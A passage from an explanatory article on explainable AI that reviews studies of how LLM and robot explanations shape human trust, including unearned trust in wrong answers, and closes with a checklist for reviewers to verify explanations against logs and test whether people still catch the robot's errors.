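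The most detailed recent experiment used a language model, not a robot. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high-school graduates science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
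|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The figures support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by 4, so people told them apart slightly better than with no explanation. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 4-point rise could easily be chance. Presenting both sides looks promising because it was the only format that clearly both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but the study is too small to settle the matter.

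More worryingly, people said the arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for R1's own written reasoning. The arguments could not describe how R1 had worked, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them after R1 had answered. When people found R1's reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't.

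*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes another experiment with a similar pattern. When the AI was wrong, people did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. They seemed to treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and paid less attention to its content.

Explanations don't always have this effect. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) had two simulated robots play a competitive board game. One robot explained its moves and the other only announced them. People rated the explaining robot as more lively and human-like, but not as more competent, intelligent, likeable or safe.

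Which kind of explanation looks better can depend on whether a researcher measures how people respond to a robot's advice or how they rate the robot. *Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming* (Tabrez, 2024) reports a study of robots that advised people. Justifications based on the robot's policy made people follow the advice more often and decide faster. Justifications based on the environment made the robot seem more intelligent, more trustworthy and easier to interpret.

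Adding a second rating scale doesn't solve this problem. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), people's satisfaction with a robot's explanations correlated strongly with their trust in the robot for all three kinds of explanation tested. When two ratings are this closely correlated, the second adds little information, and neither measures whether the trust is justified. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends combining a trust scale with a measure of behaviour, such as how much people rely on the robot.

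Two changes to the usual study would make unearned trust easier to detect. Researchers could give one group an empty explanation of the same length, such as "I waited because the conditions for inspecting were not right at that moment". If the real explanation does no better, its content isn't helping. Researchers could also include cases where the robot is wrong and count how often people notice. How often they notice probably depends on what the explanation cites. In a question-answering game with AI partners, *AI, Take the Wheel* found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%.

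### A checklist

A reviewer can work through these questions in order. If the answer to any of the first four is no, the reviewer rejects or corrects the explanation before anyone else sees it.

1. Does the log confirm the action and every cited value?
2. Does the rule behind the answer predict each action correctly, including the rare ones, on steps that the program did not use to build it?
3. With the cited variables held fixed, does the action stay the same in every state that could occur? If not, does the answer mention the other conditions?
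4. Does changing each cited variable change the action, either alone or as a needed part of a group?
5. Do near-identical states get the same reasons, unless the policy's own reasons differ?
6. Do people predict the robot or find its faults better with this explanation than with an empty one of the same length?
7. Do people still overrule the robot when it is wrong?
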